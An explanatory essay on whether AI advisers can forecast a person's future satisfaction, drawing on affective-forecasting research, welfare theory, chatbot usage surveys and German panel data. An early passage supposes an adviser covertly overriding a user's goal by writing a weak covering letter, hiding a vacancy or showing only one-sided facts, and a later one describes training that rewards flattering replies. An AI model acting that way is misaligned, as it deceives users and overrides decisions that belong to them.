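# Predicting a person's future satisfaction and revising stated goals: what AI advisers can and cannot do

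## What an AI adviser would have to predict

People change jobs, move abroad or leave a marriage partly because they expect to be more satisfied afterwards, and psychologists have found systematic errors in those expectations. Many people now also bring such decisions to AI chatbots built on large language models. Whether a chatbot could forecast a person's satisfaction better than the person can is a question for psychology and statistics, but deciding what the chatbot should do with the forecast also involves ethics.

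Suppose an engineer asks an AI adviser to help her win a director's post. The post brings more pay and longer hours, and she says it will make her happy. She is stating a preference (she wants the post) and making an affective forecast (a prediction of how she will feel once she has it). The forecast can be wrong even if the preference is sincere. She may also want the post for reasons that have little to do with happiness, such as paying for a parent's care.

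An adviser that only does what the engineer asks can improve her CV and rehearse the interview with her without predicting her future satisfaction. To make that prediction, an adviser first has to get her goal right, and her first message may not be enough for that. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on making AI systems do what people want has usually treated those wants as stable, fixed in advance and independent of the AI, and that human preferences are none of these. If the engineer states a goal after a long conversation with the adviser, the adviser may have partly shaped it.

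The adviser then forecasts how satisfied she would be with her life if she got the post and if she didn't. If it predicts she would be more satisfied without the post, it could tell her so and carry on with the application, or it could try to change her mind. It could also act on the forecast on its own, for example by drafting a weak covering letter or by leaving the vacancy out of a job search she had asked it to run.

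If she reads the forecast, thinks about her evenings and goes for a senior technical role instead, she has revised her goal, because she changed it herself after considering reasons or evidence. The limp letter overrides her preference, because the adviser acts on its own view of what is good for her, against her decision or without it. The adviser can try to change her mind, and any change she makes is a revision as long as she gets reasons she can weigh and reject. An adviser that shows her only the facts that favor one choice has begun to override her.

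The wording of her question matters too. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorts personal requests to chatbots by how much of the judgement the user hands over. She hands over the decision if she asks "Should I apply?" but keeps it if she asks for the options and their likely consequences. Forecasts fall into both groups, because a bare prediction about the future counts as a judgement handed over, while consequences set out across several options count as help with her own thinking.

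### Level forecasts and effect forecasts

A level forecast predicts how satisfied a person will be. An effect forecast predicts how much more or less satisfied she will be with one choice than with another. The engineer needs an effect forecast, and an adviser can be useless at making those even if it predicts levels well.

Suppose that three years from now she would rate her life 7.2 out of 10 with the post and 7.6 without it, so taking the post would lower her rating by 0.4 points. Adviser A predicts 7.4 in both cases. Each prediction is off by only 0.2, but together they wrongly imply that the choice makes no difference. Adviser B predicts 6.2 with the post and 6.6 without it. Each prediction is off by a full point, but the difference between them is exactly right, so she would do better to listen to B. It is also easier to predict her ratings closely, as A does, than to predict the difference,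 because a person's past ratings are a fair guide to her future ones whatever she decides.

A prediction of her life "without the post" has to allow for changes over the next three years, such as another job or a new boss. She can also only choose whether to apply, and she may be rejected. Suppose getting the post would raise her satisfaction by 0.3 points, rejection would lower it by 0.1, and she has a 30% chance of getting it. The expected effect of applying is then 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.02 points, which is close to zero even though the post itself would benefit her.

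### Measuring satisfaction

Predicting satisfaction requires a scale. The most common is the life satisfaction rating, in which a person rates her life overall, usually from 0 or 1 to 10. Britain's national statistics office, for instance, asks people how satisfied they are with their life nowadays, with 0 for "not at all" and 10 for "completely". The question takes seconds to answer, and large surveys have repeated versions of it for decades. The person answering decides what to count and how much weight to give it.

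Experienced affect is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random times of day, and they report what they are doing and how they feel. They don't have to remember anything, but the prompts interrupt them, so some go unanswered, for example during meetings. The day reconstruction method, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced in 2004, replaces the prompts with a diary. People divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each. Researchers then weight the ratings by the length of each episode to get an average for the day.

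Affect measures weight feelings by how long they last, but a life satisfaction rating need not, so the two can rank the same choice differently. Suppose the engineer would rate her life 8 with the director's post and 7 without it, because she thinks about her salary, her standing and how far she has come. She is awake for 16 hours a day. She now works for nine of them, when she rates her feelings 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and spends the other seven with family, friends or a book, when she rates them 4.5. Her average is 3.94. As a director, she would work eleven hours and have five left. If an hour of work felt the same as before, her average would drop to 3.81.

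An adviser that predicts life satisfaction would then favour the post, and one that predicts affect would advise against it, though neither would be mistaken about her. The loss in affect would also disappear if the director's work felt only slightly better than her present work, by a little under 0.2 points an hour. So an affect forecast for this choice depends heavily on what a director does all day, which the engineer may not know first-hand.

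The ranking of options can also reverse depending on when satisfaction is measured, because people get used to a new title and salary, perhaps faster than they get used to missing dinner.

### Four accounts of welfare

Which of these numbers matters depends on what welfare consists in, so better data cannot settle the question. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, and philosophers have given four main accounts of it.

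Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Experience sampling and day reconstruction come closest to measuring it. By this standard, the post in the example above makes the engineer slightly worse off, whatever she says about her life as a whole. Critics reply that people care about more than how their lives feel, since few would swap a real career for a perfect simulation of one.

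On the life-satisfaction account, her life goes well to the extent that she judges it favourably by her own standards. A life she rates 8 is better for her than one she rates 7, and the tired evenings matter only as far as she counts them in that judgment. The account's weakness is that her judgment can shift with her mood or with the people she compares herself to. As a director, she may start to compare herself with other directors.

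On desire-based accounts, a person is better off when she gets what she wants. If the engineer wants the post and gets it, she is to that extent better off, whether or not it satisfies her afterwards. Many defenders count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed, and a reliable forecast of her own satisfaction would surely be part of that information. Kirk and colleagues' point about unstable preferences is awkward here, because somebody has to decide whether to count what she wanted before she talked to the adviser or what she wanted afterwards.

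According to objective-list accounts, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Typical items on the list are friendship, knowledge, health and achievement. The director's post may add achievement but leave less time for friends. A satisfaction forecast covers at most one item on the list.

An adviser's developers could decline to choose between the accounts. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI companies should offer a mode optimised for long-term well-being, but they do not commit to a single doctrine. They rely on the weaker claim that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete and sometimes misleading stand-in for what is valuable. They point out that a woman in labour may be in great pain and extremely happy. The outcomes they would track include reduced regret, progress towards goals and better relationships, a list that draws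 on several of the accounts. An adviser could not use this list to decide what to do when progress towards the goal conflicts with relationships, as in the engineer's case.

### How many people ask

Requests like hers are common. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,505 US adults, 1,163 of whom used language models. Of those users, 43% turn to the models for major decisions. A model had played a role in a career change for 34% and in choosing a new place to live for 17%. In a survey of 2,000 UK adults, reported in the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), 31% of regular users used the models for personal and emotional support, which includes help with decisions. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites a lower figure from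 earlier surveys and usage data, with up to 20% of users regularly asking for personal advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of participants asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, but the study had only 121 participants and is a poor guide to the public.

Chat logs give smaller shares because they count conversations or messages, most of which concern something else. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they themselves should do. Health made up 27% of that group and careers 26%, or nearly 10,000 career conversations.

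The comparable figure for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is older and narrower. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, though that is still about 48 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that use outside work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of messages, and that practical guidance was one of the three most common topics. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the user base has since passed a billion people and practical guidance is still among the leading uses, but that category covers far more than life decisions.

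Cheng and colleagues analysed 140,834 messages that 52 people had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. The number of requests per person for a judgement, a decision or ready-made wording on a personal matter more than doubled each year. Total messages also doubled, so these requests held steady as a share of all messages, but they rose as a share of personal questions. The researchers had recruited people who already used chatbots for personal matters, so the growth rate may not hold for everyone.

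None of these counts shows how anyone fared. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that transcripts cannot tell them how people acted on the guidance.

### Approval now and satisfaction later

The models' training has the same gap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare a model's replies and pick the one they prefer, and training makes similar replies more likely. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) observes that, because people give this feedback at the time of the conversation, the method rewards whatever goes with immediate approval. The engineer's thumbs-up tonight can reflect only her guess about life as a director, which the adviser's reply has just influenced. A reply that makes the post sound wonderful raises the rating but leaves her satisfaction three years later unchanged, or lowers it if she applies because of the reply. Her later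 satisfaction never enters the training data. Anderson and colleagues add that companies rarely observe such outcomes, and that signals that arrive late and mixed with many other influences are hard to turn into training rewards.

An experiment on shopping advice shows how large the gap between immediate and later satisfaction can be. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a small language model as a shop assistant, using a larger model to simulate the customers who gave feedback. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer saw how the purchase had turned out. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the assistants and rate them on a five-point scale, before and after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. The rating of the version trained on immediate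 feedback fell from 3.74 to 2.65, with a regret rate of 64%. The other version was rated 3.69 and then 3.71, with a regret rate of 23%.

The two assistants' first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second. The models were small by current standards. A shopper can also find out within minutes whether a television has the right resolution, while the engineer's outcome takes years to arrive. Training an adviser for her in the same way would mean simulating her life as a director, which itself requires predicting her satisfaction. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to flatter, as long as the adviser's replies cannot influence the simulated outcome. The adviser would still learn any errors the simulator makes about directors' lives.

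## Why people misjudge how achieving a goal will feel

The engineer already expects the director's post to make her happy, so an adviser's forecast is useful only if it improves on her own. The error psychologists report most often in predictions like hers is impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings.

One of the best-known studies of this misjudgment concerns a promotion. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues wrote to people who had been considered for tenure, a permanent academic post, at the University of Texas at Austin in the previous ten years. These people rated their general happiness on a scale from 1 to 7. Current assistant professors used the same scale to predict how happy they would be at various times after getting or being denied tenure.

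| Outcome and time since the decision | Average prediction | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| No tenure, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| No tenure, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

For the first five years, the 33 forecasters expected a gap of 2.48 points between success and failure, almost five times the reported gap of 0.53. Their predictions for years six to ten were about right, so they knew that the effect would fade but misjudged how soon.

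The study was small, and only seven people in it had been denied tenure within the past five years, too few to distinguish a half-point gap from no gap. It also compared one group's predictions of how they would feel with a different group's reports of how they felt. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the assistant professors who most dreaded being denied tenure may have worked hardest to avoid it, so those who were denied it may have been the ones who minded least.

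The same paper gives some reason to doubt that people overestimate the emotional effect of success as much as that of failure. Students who had never been through a breakup predicted that their happiness two months after one would be 3.89, while students with a recent breakup reported 5.42. Single students predicted 5.79 for six months into a new relationship, close to the 5.71 to 5.91 that students in relationships reported. Gilbert and colleagues pooled these results with the tenure study and a study of voters, and found a clear bias in predictions about bad events and almost none in predictions about good ones. The engineer may therefore misjudge how rejection would feel more than how getting the post would feel.

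### Thinking only of the event

When the engineer imagines being a director three years from now, she thinks about the job and leaves out everything else that will occupy her then, such as a leaking roof or her sister's wedding. Psychologists use the term focalism for this tendency to think only of the event and forget how much else will be going on.

*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes a study of college football fans that Wilson and colleagues published in 2000. The fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Fans who first wrote out how long they would spend on classes, meals and friends in the days after the game made better forecasts, though these were still too extreme.

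A related error is the focusing illusion, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever feature one is attending to when judging a whole life. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1998 by comparing California with the Midwest. Coleman (2022), in *Affective forecasting*, reports that people in both regions rated their life satisfaction at about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5, yet both groups expected Californians to score about 0.6 points higher. Californians did like their weather more, but it counted for much less in their life satisfaction than either group supposed. Participants were judging other people rather than forecasting their own futures, but the engineer makes a similar judgement when she assumes that the directors she knows are happier than she is.

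In *Location, Location, Location*, Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) studied undergraduates whose university was about to assign them at random to a dormitory for the next three years. The students expected that a year later they would be substantially happier in a desirable dormitory than in an undesirable one. When the year had passed, the two groups were almost equally happy. In Levine and colleagues' later tabulation, the forecasts in each of the paper's two studies were too extreme by about one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. Because the dormitories were assigned at random, pre-existing differences between the two groups can't explain the result, though they might in the tenure study.

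According to Coleman, the houses differed a lot physically and much less in their social life. The students went wrong by basing their predictions on the physical differences, even though they said, when researchers asked them directly, that social life mattered more to their happiness.

It is reasonable to ignore a feature that two options share, since it cannot affect the difference between them. But it is a mistake to give the features that differ more weight than they will have in daily life. Salary and title are the most visible differences between the director's post and the engineer's present job. How much she would enjoy budget meetings is harder to see from outside and could easily matter more.

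### Coping and adaptation

People who suffer a setback usually find ways to make it hurt less. Someone turned down for a job, for example, may decide that it was wrong for them or that the panel had a favourite. Gilbert and colleagues call these defences the "psychological immune system", and they call people's failure to allow for them when predicting their feelings "immune neglect". They argue that people overlook the defences because rationalising works best when people don't notice they are doing it.

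Their study of the 1994 election for governor of Texas showed some of this. As voters left a polling station, they predicted how happy they would be in a month if their candidate lost. The researchers reached 25 of the 57 voters by telephone a month later. Those who had backed the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had predicted a happiness of 4.07 out of 7 but reported 5.33, slightly above their rating on election day. They also thought more highly of the winner, George W. Bush. On election day they had rated his prospects as governor at 2.93 and expected no change, but a month later they gave him 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so his performance as governor could not explain the increase.

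Gilbert and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by staging bad events in the laboratory and varying how easy they were to explain away. In one experiment, students received an unflattering personality assessment from either a computer program, which is easier to dismiss, or a team of skilled clinicians. Across the experiments, including one that staged rejection by a prospective employer, people predicted that their disappointment would last equally long whether or not they had a good excuse.

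Coping neglect can mislead people about how achieving a goal will feel, and it can also stop them from pursuing one. In the earlier example, rejection would lower the engineer's satisfaction by 0.1 points, and applying had an expected effect of about +0.02. If she expects rejection to lower her satisfaction by 0.5 points, she will estimate the effect of applying at 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5, or −0.26, and may never apply.

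People may overrate good outcomes, such as a promotion, because they underestimate adaptation, the fading of an event's effect as a person gets used to it. Adaptation follows both good and bad changes, and much of the evidence that people underestimate it comes from medicine. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) cites a study in which people who were not patients predicted that life on chronic dialysis would have a quality of 0.39, where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated it 0.56.

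The two groups might have used the scale differently, with a patient's 0.56 meaning something worse than a healthy person's. But Loewenstein and colleagues report that the discrepancy grew when researchers made the scale more precise, which counts against that explanation. Studies that follow the same people over time also find the error, including for a goal that people achieve. According to Coleman, kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100 within a year. It rose by 15, so they had overestimated the gain by two thirds, although the transplant was still well worth having.

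Focalism could produce the same pattern, but it would call for a different correction. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2003) tried both corrections with people who were predicting patients' quality of life. Thinking about adaptation brought their predictions closer to what patients reported, but thinking about the rest of a patient's life, much as the football fans had done for their own week, moved the predictions further away. An adviser that responds to every hopeful forecast with "think about everything else in your life" would therefore sometimes make the forecast worse.

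People also adapt to some things more readily than others. Loewenstein and colleagues single out noise as the exception, since people expect to get used to it but if anything become more irritated. They add that people adapt more slowly when they are unsure whether a situation is permanent. In a study that Coleman cites, patients with a reversible ostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, were less satisfied with their lives than patients whose ostomy was irreversible. An engineer who becomes acting director for a trial year might likewise settle in more slowly than one who knows the post is permanent.

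### Projecting present tastes

Loewenstein and colleagues treat unforeseen adaptation as one case of a more general error. Projection bias is the tendency to assume that future tastes will resemble present ones more than they will. People usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change and underestimate the distance. The simplest version of the model is a weighted average:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility under future tastes + α × utility under present tastes

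Utility here means how much the person gets out of an experience. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 she predicts correctly, and at 1 she assumes her tastes will not change.

Suppose the director's post would add 1.0 point to the engineer's satisfaction given her present tastes, when a title and a large salary are still new to her, but only 0.2 points once she is used to them. With α at 0.5, she predicts a gain of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0, or 0.6 points. The forecast will seem realistic to her because she has allowed for some adaptation, but it is three times the actual gain.

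An error of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose the longer hours would lower her satisfaction by 0.4 points, she predicts this correctly, and she never gets used to the hours. She would expect the post to raise her satisfaction by 0.2 points overall, but it would lower it by 0.2.

An experiment on snacks suggests realistic values for α. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Some chose when they were hungry and others just after lunch, and the snack would arrive when they could expect to be either hungry or full. Among hungry workers who expected to be hungry, 78% chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of full workers who expected to be full. If these figures show what people really want in each state, accurate prediction would have led 26% of hungry workers who expected to be full to choose an unhealthy snack, but 42% did.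 It would have led 78% of full workers who expected to be hungry to choose one, but only 56% did. Treating the percentages as if they were utilities gives an α of roughly 0.3 for the hungry workers and 0.4 for the full ones.

People have been hungry thousands of times and still show the bias, so experience alone does not remove it. A forecast also depends on the day a person makes it. Loewenstein and colleagues apply this to durable goods. Someone with a single chance to buy is as likely to refuse wrongly on a bad day as to buy wrongly on a good one. But someone who can buy on any day, and cannot easily undo the purchase, will tend to buy too much, because one day of unusual enthusiasm is enough to lead to a purchase. Resigning from a job is similar. If the engineer considers leaving every week for a year, she may well resign after the worst meeting of that year.

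In one model of spending, people who get used to a higher standard of living come to value income more than they expected, and may work more or retire later than they planned. A director who plans to do the job for five years and then slow down could find she no longer wants to give up the salary.

An adviser that knew α could solve the formula for the true gain. With a forecast of 0.6 and a present value of 1.0, an α of 0.5 implies a true gain of 0.2, while an α of 0.3 implies 0.43, which would be just enough to make up for the longer hours. The advice could therefore depend on α, which nobody has measured for her. Measuring it on something easier, such as her snacks, would not settle the matter, because her bias may not be equally strong for every kind of change. Loewenstein and colleagues call the single-α version too restrictive as a general definition for this reason.

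### Do people misread the question?

Much of the evidence for impact bias comes from one procedure. Researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time later. When the time comes, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues argue that people interpret the two questions differently. Someone who has just imagined losing an election takes the first to mean "how will you feel about losing?" If she answers that question and later reports her overall mood, her forecast will look wrong even if she correctly predicted how she would feel about losing.

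Researchers surveyed 394 students around the 2008 US presidential election. Before the vote, John McCain's supporters predicted that their happiness would be about 3 out of 9 if Barack Obama won, whether they were asked about their feelings in general or about the result. In the days after Obama's victory, the researchers asked some of these supporters how happy they were in general, and they were much happier than predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations. Others were asked how happy they were that Obama had won, and their answers matched the predictions to within 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers also asked a separate sample of students how they had understood the "in general" question. Between 75% and 81%, depending on the wording of the options, had taken it to be about the election.

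A third experiment tried to remove the misunderstanding. Students predicted how happy they would be in general after getting an exam result. Half first answered two extra questions, about how happy they would be with the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students who then did worse than they had expected, the average forecasting error was 1.94 points on a nine-point scale without the extra questions and 0.63 with them. The misunderstanding thus seems to have produced about two thirds of the error in this experiment.

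Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. Forecasts were too extreme by an average of 0.80 standard deviations when researchers had asked about general feelings after a delay. The average was 0.37 when they had asked about feelings about the event after a delay, and close to zero when they had asked straight away.

In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert (2013) objected that the meta-analysis left out many contrary studies, misclassified others, combined conditions designed to have opposite effects and miscoded some results. Their corrections raised the error in feelings about an event from 0.37 to 0.53 standard deviations when measured after a delay, and from about zero to between 0.35 and 0.50 when measured straight after the event. In their alternative reading of the experiments, people may take the question to be about the event because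 they expect it to occupy much of their thoughts, so the misreading would itself be a product of focalism. The extra questions in the exam study might have worked by reducing that focus.

Levine, Lench and colleagues complained in their rejoinder, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded individual studies without applying a consistent rule. Even after the recoding, the error was larger for general feelings after a delay than for the other types of question. They also checked the focalism explanation against their data and found that students who thought the election more important were no more likely to misread the question, and that students who had answered the extra questions expected to think about their grade as much as the others did.

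A new experiment in the rejoinder shows that a forecast can look accurate when feelings are measured immediately and inaccurate when they are measured minutes later. People read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Their average prediction was 4.92 out of 9. Readers who rated their feelings immediately after the full story gave an average of 4.33, which did not differ reliably from the forecast. The average rating was 3.41 after a few filler questions and 2.93 after a neutral two-minute video.

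The two camps disagree about feelings towards the event itself. They agree that people overestimate how much an event will change their feelings in general, though Levine and colleagues think the usual procedure exaggerates the error. For the engineer, general feelings matter more. She may predict quite well how proud she will be whenever she thinks about being a director. But if she thinks about it for 20 minutes of a 16-hour day, and feels two points better while she does, her average for the day rises by only about 0.04 points. Levine and colleagues reply that brief, intense feelings can still be good guides to action. For example, parents who have lost a child may feel much as they did before on most days, but they still have good reason to protect their other children from traffic.

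An adviser can use the exam experiment whichever side is right. If it asks the engineer "How happy will you be as a director?", she may answer only how she will feel about having the post. It would do better to ask that first, then whether the post will change her overall mood, and finally how satisfied she expects to be in general.

### Average error and ranking

How well people forecast also depends on how accuracy is measured. Suppose three colleagues of the engineer expect promotion to raise their satisfaction by 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9 points, but the actual gains are 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Their average bias is large, since each overestimates by 0.9, but their forecasts correctly rank who gains most and least. An adviser that knew the average bias could subtract 0.9 from each forecast and be exactly right. Now suppose three others expect gains of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 and get 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Their average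 error is zero, but anyone who used their forecasts to decide which of them should take a promotion would choose the wrong person.

Mathieu and Gosling (2012) applied this distinction in a meta-analysis of earlier forecasting studies. People did poorly when accuracy was measured by the gap between their forecasts and later feelings, but better when it was measured by the correlation between the two, which reflects how well forecasts rank people's reactions. The average correlation, which Levine and colleagues quote, was still low, at 0.28 across 16 studies, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.28 means that whichever of two people predicts greater happiness turns out to be the happier one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

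Correlations between predicted and actual feelings vary widely across single studies, and a high one is not necessarily evidence of self-knowledge. In the 2008 election study, the correlation was 0.89 for students' feelings about the result. But that figure combines Obama's supporters with McCain's, and people need little self-knowledge to predict that the winning side will be happier than the losing side. In the exam study, the correlation was 0.31, even though the group's average forecast was almost exactly right.

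Some of the correlation may have nothing to do with the event, because a cheerful person tends to predict a high rating and later give one whatever happens. The correlations also compare different people facing the same event, whereas the engineer has to compare her own possible futures. If her errors about the director's post and the senior technical role were equal, they would cancel, as adviser B's did. But the housing lottery suggests that they may not be equal, because predictions get a bigger boost for the option with the more conspicuous attractions.

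Recent work comes closer to the comparison she needs by following the same people from day to day. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, 209 people predicted each day how they would feel the next, and rated their feelings nine times a day for a week. Another 69 people kept a diary for two weeks, in which they named an upcoming unpleasant event and predicted how it would feel. People in both studies could tell in advance when a day or an event would leave them feeling better or worse than usual. The Decision Lab's *Why do we overestimate our emotional reactions to future events?*, which credits the work to Moeck and colleagues (2026), adds that the errors were smaller than those people make about major events. Ordinary days are easier to predict partly because people have had so many of them. The engineer has never been a director, and she may be partly predicting her reaction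 to an imagined job that differs from the real one. Gilbert and colleagues call this misconstrual and list it as a separate source of error.

People do not always overestimate how strongly they will feel. Colombo and colleagues (2020) found that people underestimated both their good and their bad feelings. Carlson and colleagues (2022) found overestimates in one study and no significant error in another. An adviser that assumed every hopeful forecast was too optimistic would sometimes talk people out of accurate ones. Surveys that compare people's predictions of their life satisfaction with their ratings five years later give a better idea of how often that would happen with large goals. Reports from people who already hold the job a person wants offer a separate check.

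The size of the error also differs from person to person. Hoerger and colleagues (2009) studied students' forecasts of how they would feel if their football team lost. Students who usually dealt with their emotions recovered faster than those who avoided them, but the two groups had predicted much the same reaction, so the students who dealt with their emotions made the larger error. If the engineer is resilient, an adviser that applied the average correction to her fear of rejection would correct it too little.

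## Life satisfaction forecasts checked five years later

Researchers can use the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed the same households every year since 1984, to check people's forecasts about large events over years instead of weeks. Interviewers ask people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Every year from 1991 to 2004, they also asked, "And how do you think you will feel in five years?" A person's 1995 forecast can therefore be compared with their rating in 2000 if they were still in the survey.

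Neither question mentions an event, which avoids the misreading that Levine and colleagues found when researchers first ask people to imagine one. A newly married person in the German survey hears the same questions as everyone else, so if she bases her answers mostly on her wedding, she was already thinking about it.

### Forecasts made after a life event

In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2017; final version 2019) used these answers to check forecasts after six kinds of event. Their largest samples contain more than 180,000 person-year observations, each consisting of one person's answers in one year.

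Simply subtracting outcomes from forecasts would mislead. Newly widowed people predicted an average satisfaction of 5.80 and reported 6.84 five years later, a gap of more than a point. But most of them were fairly old, and older people tend to predict too low whatever happens to them. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore compared each person with her own past. They took her ratings and forecasts from more than three years before the event as a baseline and measured how far each later moved from it, allowing for age, calendar year and other circumstances. The error is then:

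error = change in predicted satisfaction just after the event − change in actual satisfaction five years later

Just after the death, widowed people's forecasts of their life satisfaction were 0.617 points below their baseline forecasts. Five to six years after the death, their actual satisfaction was 0.017 points above its own baseline, so they had underestimated it by 0.634 points relative to baseline. Constant overoptimism doesn't add to this error, because it raises the baseline forecasts by the same amount. The comparison therefore tests how well people forecast the death's effect on their satisfaction more than how well they forecast its level.

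| Event | Actual change, first year | Predicted change | Actual change, 5–6 years on | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.241 | −0.617 | +0.017 | −0.634 |
| Unemployment | −0.818 | −0.375 | −0.161 | −0.214 |
| Unemployment after a plant closure | −1.083 | −0.630 | −0.136 | −0.494 |
| Disability | −0.648 | −0.491 | −0.291 | −0.200 |
| Marriage | +0.345 | +0.202 | +0.069 | +0.134 |
| Separation | −0.598 | +0.045 | −0.001 | +0.046 |
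| Divorce | −0.266 | +0.104 | −0.035 | +0.139 |

The errors for widowhood and both kinds of unemployment are very unlikely to be due to chance. Those for disability and marriage are statistically significant only at the looser 10% level, and those for separation and divorce are not significant even at that level.

Odermatt and Stutzer looked at plant closures separately because gloomy people might be more likely to lose their jobs, which would make the newly unemployed look like poor forecasters. A plant closure puts people out of work whether or not they are gloomy. The forecast error for the 358 people who lost their jobs this way was more than twice as large as for the unemployed in general, so earlier gloom does not explain the result.

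A widow might end up more satisfied than she predicted because she got used to living alone, or because she met someone new. People who were still widowed five years later had underestimated their satisfaction by 0.627 points, almost the same as the whole group, so unexpected new partners don't explain the error. People who remained disabled also underestimated their later satisfaction, by 0.323 points. But the few who stayed unemployed for all five years never recovered their satisfaction, and their forecasts were if anything too high. An adviser that told everyone who lost a job that they would get used to it would be wrong about those who stay unemployed.

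Marriage is the event in the table that people most obviously pursue as a goal, and the evidence that they overrate it is weak. When Odermatt and Stutzer kept only people who had given both a forecast and a rating five years later, the error shrank to about a third of its original size and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The error was also smaller and not statistically significant among couples who stayed married.

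People who had just separated forecast well on average. Their satisfaction had dropped by 0.598 points, but they expected to be back to normal in five years, and they were. This suggests that people weren't simply repeating their present rating with a small adjustment, which was a concern because the survey always asks about future satisfaction straight after present satisfaction. If they had been, those who had just separated would have been far too pessimistic.

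The estimated forecast error for divorce is slightly larger than the one for marriage but much less precise, with a standard error of 0.13 points against 0.08. Divorced people may have forecast accurately, or they may have been too optimistic by a quarter of a point.

The study's main limit is that all these forecasts come from the first interview after the event. They show how well people predict how they will adjust to a situation they are already in. Someone who asks an adviser whether to marry has not decided yet, and her forecast could be more or less accurate than a newlywed's.

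The published estimates for marriage allow a rough comparison. People's forecasts in the year before the wedding were 0.174 points above their baseline, and their satisfaction four to five years after it was 0.145 points above baseline. The difference is 0.03 points, although some of these people may not have been planning to marry when they gave the forecast. Any overestimate may concern the first months of marriage and may have had little influence on the decision to marry.

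### Buying a home

Odermatt and Stutzer (2022), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest Upon Biased Beliefs?*, applied the same method to buying a home, a goal that people choose, save for and plan. They studied 839 people who had moved from a rented home into one they had bought, and who said the purchase was their main reason for moving, rather than a new job or a growing family. The study used forecasts made shortly before the move as well as after it.

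In the last four months before moving, home buyers expected their life satisfaction in five years to be 0.359 points above their baseline. It ended up 0.105 points above, so they overestimated the gain by 0.254 points. The overestimate was 0.302 points for forecasts made in the first four months in the new home and 0.201 for those made in the rest of the first year. Forecasts made one to three years after the purchase showed no clear error.

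The buyers may still have been right to buy. Their satisfaction was 0.415 points above the baseline just after the move and 0.179 points above it six or more years later. Some of that gain may have come from other good things in their lives, since their satisfaction had started to rise well before they moved.

These forecasts are closer to the decision than the newlyweds', but most buyers have probably signed a contract four months before they move. Some of their optimism may come from justifying a choice they have already made.

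Odermatt and Stutzer repeated the analysis for other groups. A positive error in the table means that people were too optimistic.

| Group | Error, last 4 months before the move | Error, first 4 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Moved in order to own | 0.254 | 0.302 |
| Moved in order to own a house (flats excluded) | 0.357 | 0.329 |
| All new owners, whatever the reason | 0.029 | 0.161 |
| Moved from one rented home to another | −0.024 | 0.148 |
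| Moved in order to own, materialistic aims | 0.491 | 0.554 |
| Moved in order to own, other aims | −0.046 | −0.045 |

Forecasts made before the move showed no detectable error, either among new owners as a whole or among people moving between rented homes. After the move, both groups' forecasts were somewhat too optimistic, so part of the buyers' later error may reflect the pleasure of having a new home, whether bought or rented. Another 383 people bought the home they already lived in, and their satisfaction hardly changed, as they had expected.

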